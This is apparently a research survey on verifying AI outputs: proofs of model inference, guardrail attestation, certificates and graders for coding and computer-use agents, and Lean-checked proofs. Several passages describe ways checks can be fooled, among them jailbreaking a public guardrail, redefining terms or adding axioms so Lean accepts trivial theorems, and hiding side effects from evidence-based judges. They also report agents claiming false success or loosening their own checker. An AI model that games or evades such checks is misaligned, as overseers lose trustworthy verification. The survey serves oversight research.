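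A provider can also make one proof for many checkers. Assuming a processor core costs 4 cents an hour, checking a Sable proof costs 0.021 cents and rescoring the reply costs 0.032 cents. Each checker saves about 0.011 cents, so the proof's 6.4-cent cost is recovered after roughly 600 checkers. Solberg expects a fully compiled checker to take a few seconds. At three seconds, the break-even point would fall to about 220 checkers. It may be lower in practice, because anyone rescoring a single reply must first download more than 30 GB of weights and load them onto a suitable processor.

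A random audit is almost useless when one particular response must be right, so the overseer has to check that response directly. Rescoring it costs 0.03 cents but may miss small changes that look like rounding. Exact replay catches these changes if the checker has the weights and the provider uses deterministic arithmetic. Otherwise, a proof that covers every token is worth its cost of 6.4 cents, at least when the response authorises a large payment.

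Anyone relying on a proof must still trust the equations and the checker. FlashProve proves the soundness of its protocol in Lean but only tests the C++ and CUDA programs that implement it. Solberg tested Sable by corrupting each message of a proof in turn and confirming that the checker rejected the result.

### The right computation and the wrong answer

All four methods establish which computation ran, not whether its output was acceptable. If the stated model itself decided to refund the wrong item in the shop's water-bottle conversation, rescoring would match, the cryptographic proof would be valid, the hardware would sign, and an honest second party would get the same reply. Gabbay makes the same point about certificates in general, that a proof that a specification holds is no evidence that it is the right specification.

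*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* addresses safety somewhat more directly. A guardrail is a program that screens an agent's inputs or outputs for harmful content. Developers often claim to use one, but customers cannot see whether they do. In this system, the developer runs the agent and an open-source guardrail inside a trusted execution environment, which is secure hardware that signs a statement that the guardrail's code ran before the agent produced its response. Any user can check the signature offline, and the developer's agent stays private. The researchers built the system for agents based on the agent program OpenClaw.

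If the hardware is trustworthy, an accepted attestation shows that the advertised guardrail ran, but not that the response is safe. The researchers warn that a malicious developer could jailbreak the guardrail by crafting text that makes it approve what it should block. This is easier for the developer because the guardrail's code is public and nobody else can see the agent. Users therefore still need tests of how often the guardrail misses harmful output, including tests by people deliberately trying to get past it.

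## Coding agents: written arguments, formal proofs and test runs

A cryptographic proof can establish which model wrote a piece of code, but not whether the code works. To find that out, an overseer usually runs it. A coding agent typically produces a patch, a set of changes to a project's repository of source files. Most repositories include tests, small programs that run part of the code and compare the result with the expected one. The overseer applies the patch and runs the tests to see whether any fail.

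Before anyone can test a coding agent's patch, someone has to install the right versions of the project's dependencies. Judging each patch can require a fresh copy of the repository, a build, an isolated container and a test run, as He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Interpretation*, and training a coding agent can involve judging around 100,000 patches. Tests also cover only the cases their writers thought of. The agent could instead write an argument for a person to read, or a formal proof for a program to check, showing that the patch works.

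### Filling in a form instead of running the code

In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) give an agent two patches for the same bug and ask whether both would produce the same test results. The agent can search and read the repository for up to 100 steps, but it cannot run the repository's code. It must fill in a form from its prompt, which Ugare and Chandra call a certificate, stating what each patch changes and what the tests check. For every test, it must say whether each patch passes and trace the execution behind that result. If the results differ, it must name a test that one patch passes and the other fails.

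One of their examples comes from Django, a widely used web framework that printed two-digit years incorrectly for dates before the year 1000. Two agents proposed different fixes:

```
Patch 1:  format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]
Patch 2:  '%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)
```

Patch 1 calls `format` on the year and keeps the last two characters. For the year 476, Python's built-in `format` function gives "0476", so the result would be "76". Patch 2 takes the remainder of 476 divided by 100 and also gets "76". An agent that reasoned without the form concluded that the patches were equivalent. With the form, the agent had to trace the call, so it searched for the definition of `format`. On line 340 of the same file, it found another function of that name, which expects a date instead of a number. Python uses the file's own function instead of the built-in one, so Patch 1 crashes and Patch 2 works.

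Ugare and Chandra tested the form on 170 pairs of patches chosen to be hard to tell apart. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, accuracy rose from 78.2% to 88.8%, and the average number of steps rose from 10.1 to 28.2. Their percentages correspond to 100 pairs with the same test results and 70 with different ones. With the form, the agent recognised 93 of the 100 matching pairs, up from 78, and 58 of the 70 differing pairs, up from 55, so most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. An overseer who wants to keep bad patches out cares more about the 12 differing pairs that the agent still called equivalent, a soundness error of 17%.

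A second experiment was closer to practical use. The agent compared 200 patches written by another agent, half of them correct, with a patch known to be right. It was 93.0% accurate with the form and 87.0% without it. A single call to the model, with the modified files in the prompt and no exploration, was 87.5% accurate, so letting Opus explore the repository helped only when it also had to fill in the form. Exploring and filling in the form took about 38 steps per patch.

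Ugare and Chandra describe three kinds of remaining error. Sometimes the agent assumed what a function did without tracing it fully. When the source code of an outside library was missing, it guessed the library's behaviour from its function names. In other cases it noticed a real difference between the patches but wrongly decided that the difference would not affect any test.

An accuracy of 93% is also less reassuring when most patches are incorrect. Suppose the agent misjudges 7% of correct patches and 7% of incorrect ones, and only 100 of 1,000 patches are correct. It accepts 93 correct patches and 63 incorrect ones, so about 40% of the patches it accepts are wrong. Training a model on these verdicts would often reward code that fails.

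The form also helped Opus 4.5 more than the smaller Sonnet 4.5. On 15 questions about how code behaves, it raised Opus's score from 78.3% to 87.0% and Sonnet's from 84.2% to 84.8%. On a task of finding the faulty lines behind 90 bugs, it raised Opus's score by about five percentage points and slightly lowered Sonnet's.

### When reading costs less than running

Ugare and Chandra argue that their method could spare developers the expense of setting up an environment for each repository. They count the agent's steps but do not compare its cost with that of running the tests.

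The costs have the opposite shape from those of a packet filter's proof. Here the tests have the large set-up cost, F, and a small cost per use, r. The written argument needs no set-up but costs more per patch, c. It is therefore cheaper only for fewer than

N = F/(c − r)

patches. Suppose, with invented figures, that building the environment costs $20, a test run costs 5 cents and a written argument costs $1. The argument is cheaper for up to 21 patches, and after that the tests are. Training often involves many attempts at the same task, which favours the tests. A reviewer who has to judge one patch in an old project that nobody can build any more may do better with the argument.

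Ugare and Chandra acknowledge that no independent program checks the completed form, though they designed it to be easier for a person to check than the agent's full trajectory. They scored only the agent's final answers because judging each step would have required experts. A detailed argument can also be wrong. On one question, the agent traced five functions but missed later code that already handled the problem it had found. A reader could catch that mistake only by tracing the code further than the agent did, which is the work a certificate is supposed to save.

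*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reuse part of this work. An agent explores the repository once per bug and writes a checklist of roughly 13 to 26 items, such as whether the patch handles a particular edge case. Each item has a weight from 1 to 3. A second model then reads each proposed patch and marks every item as met or not, and the patch's score is the total weight of the items met divided by the total weight of all items. The work of writing the checklist is shared across all the patches for that bug.

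The checklists were tested on 500 bugs, with 16 patches for each from the model Qwen3-Coder. Choosing the patch with the highest score solved 54.2% of the bugs, compared with 49.0% when choosing with tests written by an agent and 39.6% when choosing at random. Choosing with the project's own tests, which the agents could not see, would have solved 65.6%. A checklist is therefore a good substitute when the only available tests are ones an agent has to write, but it falls well short of the project's own tests.

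Checklists can also find problems that tests miss. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 examine patches that passed the real tests but scored below 0.7 on the checklist. It rated 54% of the failed items useful, often because the patch did not address the underlying cause of the bug or an edge case. The other 46% were mostly unhelpful, for example because the checklist required one particular fix. These percentages depend on one model's assessment of another model's checklist, so they are only a rough guide.

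### Fixed rules for evidence

He and colleagues add a checker to the written argument. In their system, AGINT, the model proposes entries for a form, and an ordinary program called a harness admits or rejects them and grades their evidence. An entry is "filled" if it contains only the model's own words, "cited" if it also refers to a file and line that exist, and "witnessed" if the harness has run something and observed the result. The model cannot raise a grade by writing that it ran a test.

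The harness also blocks the model from accepting a patch if the form records a failing test, and from giving any verdict while a required analysis is missing. Anyone with the finished form and the repository can reapply these rules without calling the model. To test this, He and colleagues shuffled the entries of recorded forms 25 times each, and the harness produced the same decision every time.

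This check takes little compute because a "cited" grade requires only that the line exists. The line may not support what the model wrote about it. In the Django example, an agent could cite the line containing `format` and still describe the wrong function.

He and colleagues compared AGINT with an unstructured agent and with Ugare and Chandra's form on newer patches. The agent had to predict whether a single patch would pass its tests, without a correct patch for comparison. Half of the patches in each set were bad, so guessing would score about 50%.

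| Model | Set of patches | Unstructured agent | Ugare and Chandra's form | AGINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench-Live (128) | 69.5% | 68.8% | 70.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | DeepSWE (200) | 65.5% | 69.0% | 71.0% |
| GLM-5 | SWE-bench-Live (128) | 54.7% | 53.1% | 63.0% |
| GLM-5 | DeepSWE (200) | 48.5% | 49.5% | 50.7% |

With Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench-Live, the unstructured agent and the form differ by a single patch. He et al. ran those two methods only once, so gaps of a few points in the table mean little. GLM-5's larger gain came mainly from rejecting more bad patches, since without AGINT it accepted nearly all of them. The best score, 71%, is still far below the 93% in Ugare and Chandra's experiment. The drop is probably due partly to the missing reference patch and partly to harder tasks, since a typical DeepSWE solution is 844 lines long. None of the written arguments in the comparison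 is nearly reliable enough to replace a test run for patches like these.

### A failing input as a certificate

AGINT's highest grade requires running code. He et al. used AGINT on warnings from static analysers, which are programs that read source code and flag possible bugs. Many of these warnings are false alarms. The agent has to write a small program that triggers the suspected bug. The harness then runs that program and confirms that the failure happens at the flagged line.

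Such a program is a certificate in the full sense. It may take many attempts to find but only one run to check, like a counterexample to a neural certificate, so here checking the certificate means replaying a run. The program certifies only that the bug exists, so if the agent finds no failing input, the code may still contain the bug.

With GLM-5, AGINT confirmed 293 of 475 warnings about null dereferences, in which a program tries to use an object that does not exist. The same model with an ordinary command line confirmed 253. For resource leaks, such as files that a program never closes, AGINT confirmed 62 of 117 warnings and the command-line agent 58. AGINT cost $3.66 per warning and the command-line agent $8.83. Across both kinds of bug, AGINT cost roughly $6 per confirmed bug and the command-line agent roughly $17.

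He and colleagues also tested whether the harness would confirm nonexistent bugs. They used 142 pairs of small programs, each with a faulty version and a repaired one. AGINT confirmed the bug in all 142 faulty programs and in none of the repaired ones, although the agent submitted attempts for 138 of the repaired programs. By the zero-failure bound, this supports a false-confirmation rate below about 2% for similar programs. The result is weaker evidence about an agent that tries to cheat. When He and colleagues wrote fake crash reports by hand, two would have passed the part of the harness that recognises crashes.

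### What Lean checks and what it takes on trust

To show that a bug is absent for every possible input, the agent needs a proof. Many recent projects write theirs in Lean, which has one language for both definitions and proofs. Slides by Leo de Moura, Lean's creator, use a simple example: if n is odd, so is n². The file first defines "odd" to mean that n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k. For such an n,

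n² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1

so 2k² + 2k is the number that shows n² to be odd.

In Lean, a finished proof is an expression, and the theorem is the type of that expression, much as "whole number" is the type of 7. A small program called the kernel works out the expression's type by fixed rules and accepts the proof if that type matches the theorem. People and AI systems usually construct the expression with commands called tactics instead of writing it all out, but the kernel checks only the result. A faulty tactic or a dishonest agent therefore cannot get a false theorem accepted unless the kernel has a bug.

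The kernel does not check whether the theorem is the one the overseer wanted. Suppose an agent changes the definition of "odd" so that n is odd if n = k for some whole number k. Every whole number is then "odd", the theorem is trivial, and the kernel accepts it. An agent could also add an axiom (a statement that Lean accepts without proof) that the square of an odd number is odd. A discussion on Lean Zulip, the community's forum, describes reviewers pointing out both kinds of fault in supposed proofs.

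Lean's *Comparator* automates much of this audit. The overseer writes a challenge file containing the theorem and its definitions, with a placeholder where the proof should go. The prover supplies a solution file. Comparator then checks that the theorem and every definition it uses are the same in both files, that the proof relies only on axioms the overseer permits, and that the kernel accepts the proof. The example configuration permits three standard axioms, including the axiom of choice.

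The overseer must still trust the challenge file and its imports, the kernel, and the sandbox that isolates the solution while Lean compiles it. Compiling the solution outside the sandbox first could invalidate the check, because a malicious solution might alter the challenge file. Overseers worried about kernel bugs can require that a second, independently written kernel also accept the proof.

Some challenges leave a definition for the prover to fill in, and these are easy to exploit. Suppose the prover must supply a statement S, meant to be either "true" or "false", and prove that S is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The prover can instead define S as the Riemann hypothesis and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. Lean's documentation therefore requires a further check, possibly by a person, whenever the prover supplies a definition.

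A theorem may also depend on assumptions about the world. *StatClaim* (Manathunga, 2026) presents a language for planning statistical studies that lists these assumptions beside each result. For a study with two groups of 50 people, it can prove in Lean that a standard test gives a false positive at most 5% of the time, and it lists the assumptions that samples are independent and group sizes are fixed in advance. If the researcher says the study may stop early depending on the data but doesn't specify how, StatClaim leaves the claim unproved. It also labels claims that rest on a citation or on the researcher's word, so that readers don't mistake them for proved ones.

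### Ten thousand agents and one theorem

In September 2026, OpenAI used a large group of AI agents to settle whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on it. The question is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute published in 2000 with a prize of $1 million each.

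According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. They sent 2.7 million messages, produced about 130 billion tokens of output, and found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, the output alone would cost $3.25 million. Replaying the search would cost about as much and would not help determine whether the theorem is true. A new run might fail to find a proof, and an exact replay would only reproduce the same argument, including any mistakes.

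The agents' trajectories do not matter once there is a proof to check. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the argument in Lean and verify it. OpenAI does not give a separate time for the final check, which therefore took at most 17 hours. OpenAI's public repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, contains the Lean files, two commands for building them and instructions for checking them with Comparator. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can therefore repeat the check without taking the company's word for the mathematics. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

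Producing the certificate added about a fifth to the elapsed time, although OpenAI does not say how much computing it took. The cryptographic proofs of language-model inference took 50 to 90 times as much computing as the inference they certified. A Lean proof can take relatively little computing because it covers only the argument that worked, while a proof of inference must cover every step the model took.

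Until recently, writing the Lean version would have taken the most time. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, recalls a rule of thumb from 2005 that formalising one page of a mathematics textbook takes about 40 hours. At that rate, the 166-page proof would have taken 6,640 hours, or more than three years of full-time work.

Someone still has to read the theorem's statement. The force acting on the fluid must be smooth, because otherwise a mathematician could apply an infinite force and the fluid would reach infinite speed. If the Lean definitions had omitted that condition, the kernel would have accepted a proof of a trivial statement. A reader can check the definitions against the Clay Institute's official description, which lists four possible answers, labelled A to D. OpenAI proved C and D, in which smooth motion breaks down in unbounded space and in periodically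 repeating space, respectively.

This is close to an ideal case for a certificate, since the search was enormous and experts had written the specification 26 years earlier. Most software has neither advantage. Ugare and Chandra chose written arguments partly because a formal proof about an ordinary repository would first need a mathematical description of every language and framework it uses.

### An agent-written compiler with a correctness proof

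A compiler, which translates a program into instructions for a processor, has an unusually clear specification. The translated program must behave as the original would. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (Rinard, 2026) studies Axon, a compiler written entirely by a coding agent under human supervision. A proof in Lean shows that Axon's central parts translate every program correctly.

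Each time Axon runs an optimisation, a step that rewrites a program to make it faster, the optimisation supplies a certificate for that particular rewrite, much as a packet filter came with its own proof. Axon does not prove its optimisations correct in advance. The certificate matches each instruction in the new program with a place in the old one and states which values must be equal there. For each step the new program can take, it also gives the steps in the old program that have the same effect. A checker tests 31 conditions. If any of them fails, Axon discards the rewrite and continues with the old program, which loses some speed but cannot cause a wrong translation.

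A separate Lean proof shows that the checker is sound, i.e. that it never accepts a rewrite that changes the program's meaning. The proof doesn't establish how many valid certificates the checker rejects. The Lean proofs also don't cover the parser, which reads the source text, or the printer, which writes the final instructions. They rely on a mathematical model of the processor, and nobody can prove that the model matches the real chip.

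Rinard had agents test all these parts with randomly generated programs and repair the defects they found. For the processor model, the agents ran short instruction sequences on both the model and a real machine. Of the first 8,200 sequences, 82% exposed a defect. For the parser, they printed random programs as text and read them back in. All 13.77 million attempts failed, apparently because nobody had tried Axon's source printer with its parser. To test the optimisations, they compiled random programs and collected the rejected certificates.

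| What the agents repaired | Repairs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Processor model and instruction printer | 5 | $19.19 |
| Parser and source printer | 4 | $5.38 |
| Optimisations and the certificates they produce | 6 | $31.24 |
| Certificate checker | 8 | $117.26 |

The costs are based on the published prices for Opus 4.8. The costs in the last two rows are the sums of Rinard's figures for the successful repair sessions.

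A few repairs fixed all the failures. After the first five, another 4,600 instruction sequences ran without a mismatch, and after the four repairs to the parser and source printer, 18 million programs passed. Rinard took this as evidence that the agent had not simply tailored Axon to the small set of benchmarks used in development. The compiler handles a fairly small language, and a compiler for a larger language may have more varied faults.

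The nine defects in the first two rows were in code or assumptions that the correctness proof relied on but did not verify. One, which only running the instructions exposed, was in the model's rule for comparing decimal numbers. The rule treated their binary codes as whole numbers, which works for positive numbers but reverses the order of negative ones, so −1 counted as less than −2. A program could therefore have a valid proof of correct translation and still take the wrong branch on a real processor.

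Checking the certificates caught a different kind of fault, in which an optimisation stored two values in the same register while the program still needed one of them. By Rinard's account, this was the only one of the 14 repaired causes of rejection in which the rewrite itself was wrong. Five others were errors in how an optimisation produced its certificate, such as claiming more than was true. In the remaining eight, the checker had rejected a valid certificate. For instance, one condition required proof that the program could continue correctly along a branch it would never take.

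The agent could loosen the checker that judges its work, which would normally be alarming, but it also had to repair the Lean proof that the checker accepts only correct rewrites. A change that made the checker unsound should therefore have left the agent without a valid proof. This extra work helps explain why repairs to the checker cost about $15 on average, compared with $5 for repairs to the optimisations. The most expensive repair took 79 minutes, cost $43.54 and added 196 lines to the proofs and their specifications.

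An overseer can therefore ignore most of the agent's changes to the checker, but must review the theorem and the axioms. For example, when the agent repaired the decimal comparison, it corrected the model and also rewrote an axiom about comparing decimals. Rinard reports that the main theorems stayed the same and that the agent added no new axioms. But Lean accepts axioms without proof, so a mistake in the rewritten one would have got past the kernel. The way to look for such a mistake is to test against the real processor.

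### Proofs attached to other answers

Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, propose extending this approach from programs to an AI system's other answers. In their scheme, called proof-carrying output, an authority publishes a precise rule, and the system returns its answer, such as a tax calculation, with a proof that the answer obeys the rule. Before anyone acts on the answer, the user makes a cryptographic commitment to the question, rule, answer, proof and time, and records it in a ledger that nobody can rewrite. An auditor can later ask to see the proof and check that it matches the commitment.

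A program must always be able to evaluate the rule. For an ordinary tax return, the overseer could repeat the calculation in a fraction of a second, so the proof would save very little computing. The dated record is more useful there because it prevents the user from inventing a justification afterwards.

Avni and colleagues exclude free-form text and leave it to separate methods to check whether the rule is correct and the inputs are genuine. A valid proof can show that the tax follows from the stated income, but the overseer has to look at the bank records to find out whether that income is right.

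## Computer-use agents: reading the system's true state

Most benchmarks for computer-use agents also check the records an agent leaves behind. These agents work through the same screens, clicks and keystrokes as a person, for example to book a flight or edit a spreadsheet. The tester starts the agent in a copy of the system with known contents, lets it work, and then runs a script that reads the resulting files, settings or database. This privileged-state check needs neither a proof nor a second run. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the script inspects a virtual machine. On AndroidWorld, it inspects an emulated phone, and on WorkArena, it inspects the records of ServiceNow, a business platform.

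### Grading a cancelled booking

In one task from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, a customer wants to cancel flight reservations XEHM4B and 59XX6W and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The simplest check is a query that counts the cancelled bookings:

```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM reservations
WHERE id IN ('XEHM4B', '59XX6W') AND status = 'cancelled'
```

The agent passes if the answer is 2, but the answer is still 2 if the agent also cancels 7WPL39, a $402 booking the customer wanted to keep. τ²-bench would catch the extra cancellation because it compares the whole database, as τ-bench does.

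τ²-bench also keeps τ-bench's search for the right sum in the agent's reply, which can go wrong. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, describe a run in which the agent took all five expected actions and left the database exactly as required. It told the customer that the two remaining bookings cost $402 + $306 = $708. The benchmark failed the run because the reply did not contain "1628", a total that included the bookings the customer was cancelling.

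The same grader can also reward an agent for doing nothing. In another task, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent handed the conversation to a human without returning either one. The run passed because the database was unchanged and no rule required a return.

Some mistakes show up only in the stored data. *OfficePrism* (2026) describes a run in which everything the user could see was correct but a field in the database had the wrong type, as when software saves a number as text. Other mistakes don't appear in the data. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final records with a correct version in all 507 of its cases, and adds separate checks, such as whether the agent revealed a hotel's confidential classification.

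### How often the graders are wrong

Vaghasiya and colleagues had three experts review 112 τ²-bench runs. The grader's results differed from the experts' on 11 runs (9.8%), failing eight successful runs and passing three unsuccessful ones. On BFCL v4, which compares the full state of simulated software, the grader was wrong on 40 of 200 tasks, sometimes because of punctuation or a field unrelated to the request. Two benchmarks that use language models as graders had error rates of 13.5% and 30.5%. The experts' review took about 10.8 minutes per task, so few overseers could review every run this way.

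Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. In 16 the agent had succeeded, and in another seven the task was impossible. OSWorld's scripts were wrong about 10 of 57 runs, mostly because they rejected valid alternative solutions. One OSWorld task concerned the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts among 24 WorkArena runs, but by the zero-failure bound, a sample of that size supports only the conclusion that the error rate is below about 12%.

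Their audit covered only failures, so it cannot show how often a grader passes a bad run. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) tests for that error by altering correct runs, for example so that the agent makes the same change twice. A separate program reads the database to confirm that the extra change took effect, and then the benchmark's own grader evaluates the run. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) similarly tests its own scoring program by damaging each test database beforehand and requiring the program to detect the damage.

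A faulty grader also distorts the measured accuracy of any checker compared against it. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents VAGEN, a verifier agent that can look through a recording and inspect the machine. VAGEN agreed with OSWorld's scripts on 83.1% of one agent's runs but with human reviewers on 92.9%, so more than half of its apparent errors came from the scripts.

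### How VeriCUA writes its own checks

People wrote these scripts one task at a time, and most tasks that users give an agent have no script. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) automates the work. Its system starts after the agent finishes and can inspect either the live machine or a recording of the run.

Suppose an Android phone user asks an agent for one video. Before the agent starts, the test program records what the phone's apps have stored. Afterwards, VeriCUA looks at the installed apps, folders and database layouts. A language model then turns the instruction into requirements, here that exactly one new video exists. Its prompt forbids it to add conditions of its own, such as requiring a particular folder. It may look in a folder it has found, but a video saved elsewhere still counts.

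For each essential requirement, the model tries to write two checkers that look in different places. A checker consists of read-only commands from a fixed list and a test of what they return, such as whether the number of new videos is 1. The test can be a line of Python or a call to a judge model, which is used for questions such as whether a picture shows the right thing. Ordinary code runs the commands and rejects any finding that does not cite a command it ran, much as AGINT's harness did for coding agents.

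VeriCUA can use the agent's claim that it has finished to decide where to look, but not as proof that a requirement is met. On a live machine, it marks a requirement as met after one confirmation from stored data, and as unmet only after two separate refutations. The run succeeds if every essential requirement is marked as met and fails if any is marked as unmet. Otherwise, VeriCUA abstains.

In one of Sun and colleagues' test runs, the agent recorded three clips instead of one and reported success. Two simpler checkers accepted the run, but VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media store and rejected it.

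### Fewer false passes

The first of those simpler checkers is a single-call judge, a model that receives the instruction and the final screenshot and returns a one-word answer. The second is a script that a model writes without first exploring the apps. The table compares each method's verdicts with those of the benchmark's official grader and counts VeriCUA's abstentions as failures. Figures in brackets show the share of failed runs that each method passed. ScienceBoard tests agents on scientific software.

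| Environment | Single-call judge | Generated script | VeriCUA | VeriCUA abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 78.4% (15.4%) | 82.4% (16.9%) | 90.5% (7.7%) | 18% |
| OSWorld | 73.4% (27.9%) | 75.9% (25.9%) | 79.5% (13.9%) | 22% |
| ScienceBoard | 71.6% (24.8%) | 76.9% (21.7%) | 86.4% (5.4%) | 30% |

Accuracy is a poor guide on ScienceBoard because the agent succeeded in only 40 of 169 runs. A checker that rejected every run would be right 76% of the time, more often than the single-call judge. Counting the runs each method passed is more useful. The judge passed 56 runs, including 32 failures. The generated script passed 57, including 28 failures. VeriCUA passed 31, including seven failures, and found as many real successes as the judge (24). An overseer who trains a new agent on the passed runs would therefore get far less bad data from VeriCUA.

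Some of VeriCUA's apparent mistakes are probably errors by the official grading scripts. VeriCUA passed 28 OSWorld runs that the scripts had marked as failures, and Sun and colleagues judge that the scripts were wrong about 18 of them.

The comparison is less favourable to VeriCUA on recordings. Sun and colleagues used OSReward, a set of 1,019 recorded runs with human labels, 284 of which are especially hard to judge. With Gemini 3 Flash, VeriCUA judged 70.4% of the hard runs correctly, compared with 57.4% for a single call to the same model. Running the single-call judge ten times raised its score only to 58.5%. But a single call to a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 69.7% on the hard runs and 89.7% on the full set, where VeriCUA scored 87.2%. An overseer who has only recordings may do just as well to pay for a stronger model as the judge.

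VeriCUA makes tens of tool and model calls per run, which Sun and colleagues describe as an order of magnitude more than a single-call judge. The gap seems even larger on recordings when measured in tokens. VeriCUA used 345,000 to 378,000 tokens per OSReward run, while three simpler judges together used about 34,000 over four calls.

### What the live machine adds to a recording

On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA used about 39,000 tokens and took 97 seconds per run. The tasks differ from those in OSReward, so this is not a controlled comparison, but reading a database entry takes less work than searching a long series of screenshots for signs of it. Most of that time went to writing checkers and evaluating their results. Exploring the phone and running the commands took less than ten seconds.

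Sun and colleagues found that VeriCUA reached a verdict on 82% of runs when it could check the phone's files and databases as well as its screen, and on 45% when it had the screen alone. It wrongly passed three failed runs in each setup.

If a recording contains no evidence about a requirement, VeriCUA leaves that requirement open and falls back on a single-call judgement it made before exploring. This happened on 23% of recorded runs from WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks. In one test, screenshots alone settled only a third of the runs. Adding each page's accessibility tree, the text description browsers provide for screen readers, raised this to 75%. Overall accuracy stayed at 80.0%, so the extra evidence made more verdicts checkable but did not make them correct more often.

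Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the value of live access more directly with a different system, also called *VeriCUA*. They trained a small model to decide what to inspect and when to stop. It agreed with OSWorld's graders on 74.1% of runs when it had only the recording, and on 82.0% when it could send a second agent up to twice to inspect the machine. In one task, the agent had to turn off a presentation program's Presenter Console, a setting the recording never showed. The trained model told the second agent to look under Tools, then Options, which took two steps. Without that hint, the second agent gave up after nine steps.

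VAGEN gained less from live access. Without its tools for inspecting the machine, its agreement with OSWorld's scripts fell from 83.1% to 78.5%. A full check took 17.4 steps on average, while the agent under test took 28.5 to do the task. Verifying a result through the screen therefore takes less work than producing it, but still far more than a database query.

### Letting the agent choose the evidence

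The checker would have less to read if the agent pointed it to the relevant evidence. In *SmartSnap*, Cai, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained phone agents to finish each task by submitting evidence of success. The agent selects steps from its own history by number, and ordinary code copies each action and its result into the submission. The agent does not write its own account because it would have an incentive to leave out its failures. It may also take extra steps to create better evidence, such as opening the list of expenses after adding one. A judge model sees only the submission.

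The trained agents submitted an average of about 1.5 steps as evidence, from runs of up to 30. Qwen3-8B's success rate on 138 test tasks rose from 10.1% to 36.2% after training. Ordinary training on example runs, without any evidence, raised it only to 19.6%. Another model scored these tests by reading the whole runs. Cai and colleagues do not report how often the judge would reach the same verdict from the full run as from the selected steps, so their results show that its verdicts were good enough to train on but not how accurate they were.

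The judge assumes that anything the evidence does not show did not happen. This rule is cautious for the actions a task requires, since the agent has to show that it saved the expense, but lenient for side effects. If the agent also deleted another expense and leaves that step out of its evidence, the judge assumes the deletion never happened. Cai and colleagues penalise long submissions, partly because too much evidence might mislead the judge, and the penalty gives the agent another reason to leave the deletion out. A genuine screenshot can also mislead if the agent later undid the change it shows.

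The checker can make the selection instead. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a model rates every screenshot for its relevance to each requirement, and the checker then studies the most relevant ones. A separate pass looks for unrequested side effects, such as an extra warranty in the shopping basket, because nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do wrong. This checker passed 1% to 8% of failed runs, compared with at least 22% for one earlier judge and at least 45% for another. It saves less reading than SmartSnap because a model has to look at every screenshot at least once.

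Some agents have no good evidence to submit. In *EVIDENT*, Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave agents 220 web tasks and recorded whether they answered correctly and whether they had seen the evidence for their answers. Agents often did one without the other, especially in tasks that depended on images or context. An agent that guesses correctly passes a check of its answer but cannot point to a page that supports that answer.

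*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) turns finished runs into what it calls evidence-backed certificates, which a reader can inspect, replay and challenge. In one case, a benchmark rewarded a program that broke the task's stated condition, and the verifier kept a counterexample that anyone can run. That counterexample is a certificate in the strict sense, like the failing programs that AGINT collected. Screenshots are weaker evidence because somebody still has to judge what they show.

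### Why running it again often fails

Testers often delete the environment after a run, as Cai and colleagues point out, so an overseer who arrives later may find nothing left to inspect. On a live website, repeating the agent's recorded clicks may not restore that environment, because the page may have changed since the run. Dong and colleagues audited 23 runs from AssistantBench, which uses the open web, and found that five were on tasks that no longer worked, for reasons such as a dead search engine or a CAPTCHA that blocked the agent. A replay of an earlier successful run would run into the same obstacles.

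Replaying actions on a live site also repeats their effects. If the agent bought a train ticket, repeating its clicks buys another one. Replaying from a log of stored responses, as Nakajima's system does, avoids this, but the log contains only what the agent saw. A checker cannot use it to tell whether a file that nobody opened again contains the right text.

Even in a sealed test environment, the same clicks may produce different results. A window may open a moment later than before, so a click lands on the wrong button. Unsaved edits can also differ even when two screenshots are identical. In their tests of the second VeriCUA, Wang and colleagues repeated each run six times from a clean start and kept it only if the outcome was the same every time and the final screens were nearly identical. This made the comparison between checkers fair but excluded the unstable runs.

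A snapshot of the whole machine is more reliable. Sun and colleagues save the phone's state when the agent finishes and can restore it in about fifteen seconds, so several checkers can examine the same result. Cui and colleagues found that snapshots of desktop machines were slow to restore and expensive to store. Snapshots also require access to the system, and nobody outside an airline can take one of its booking system.

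### When looking is cheapest

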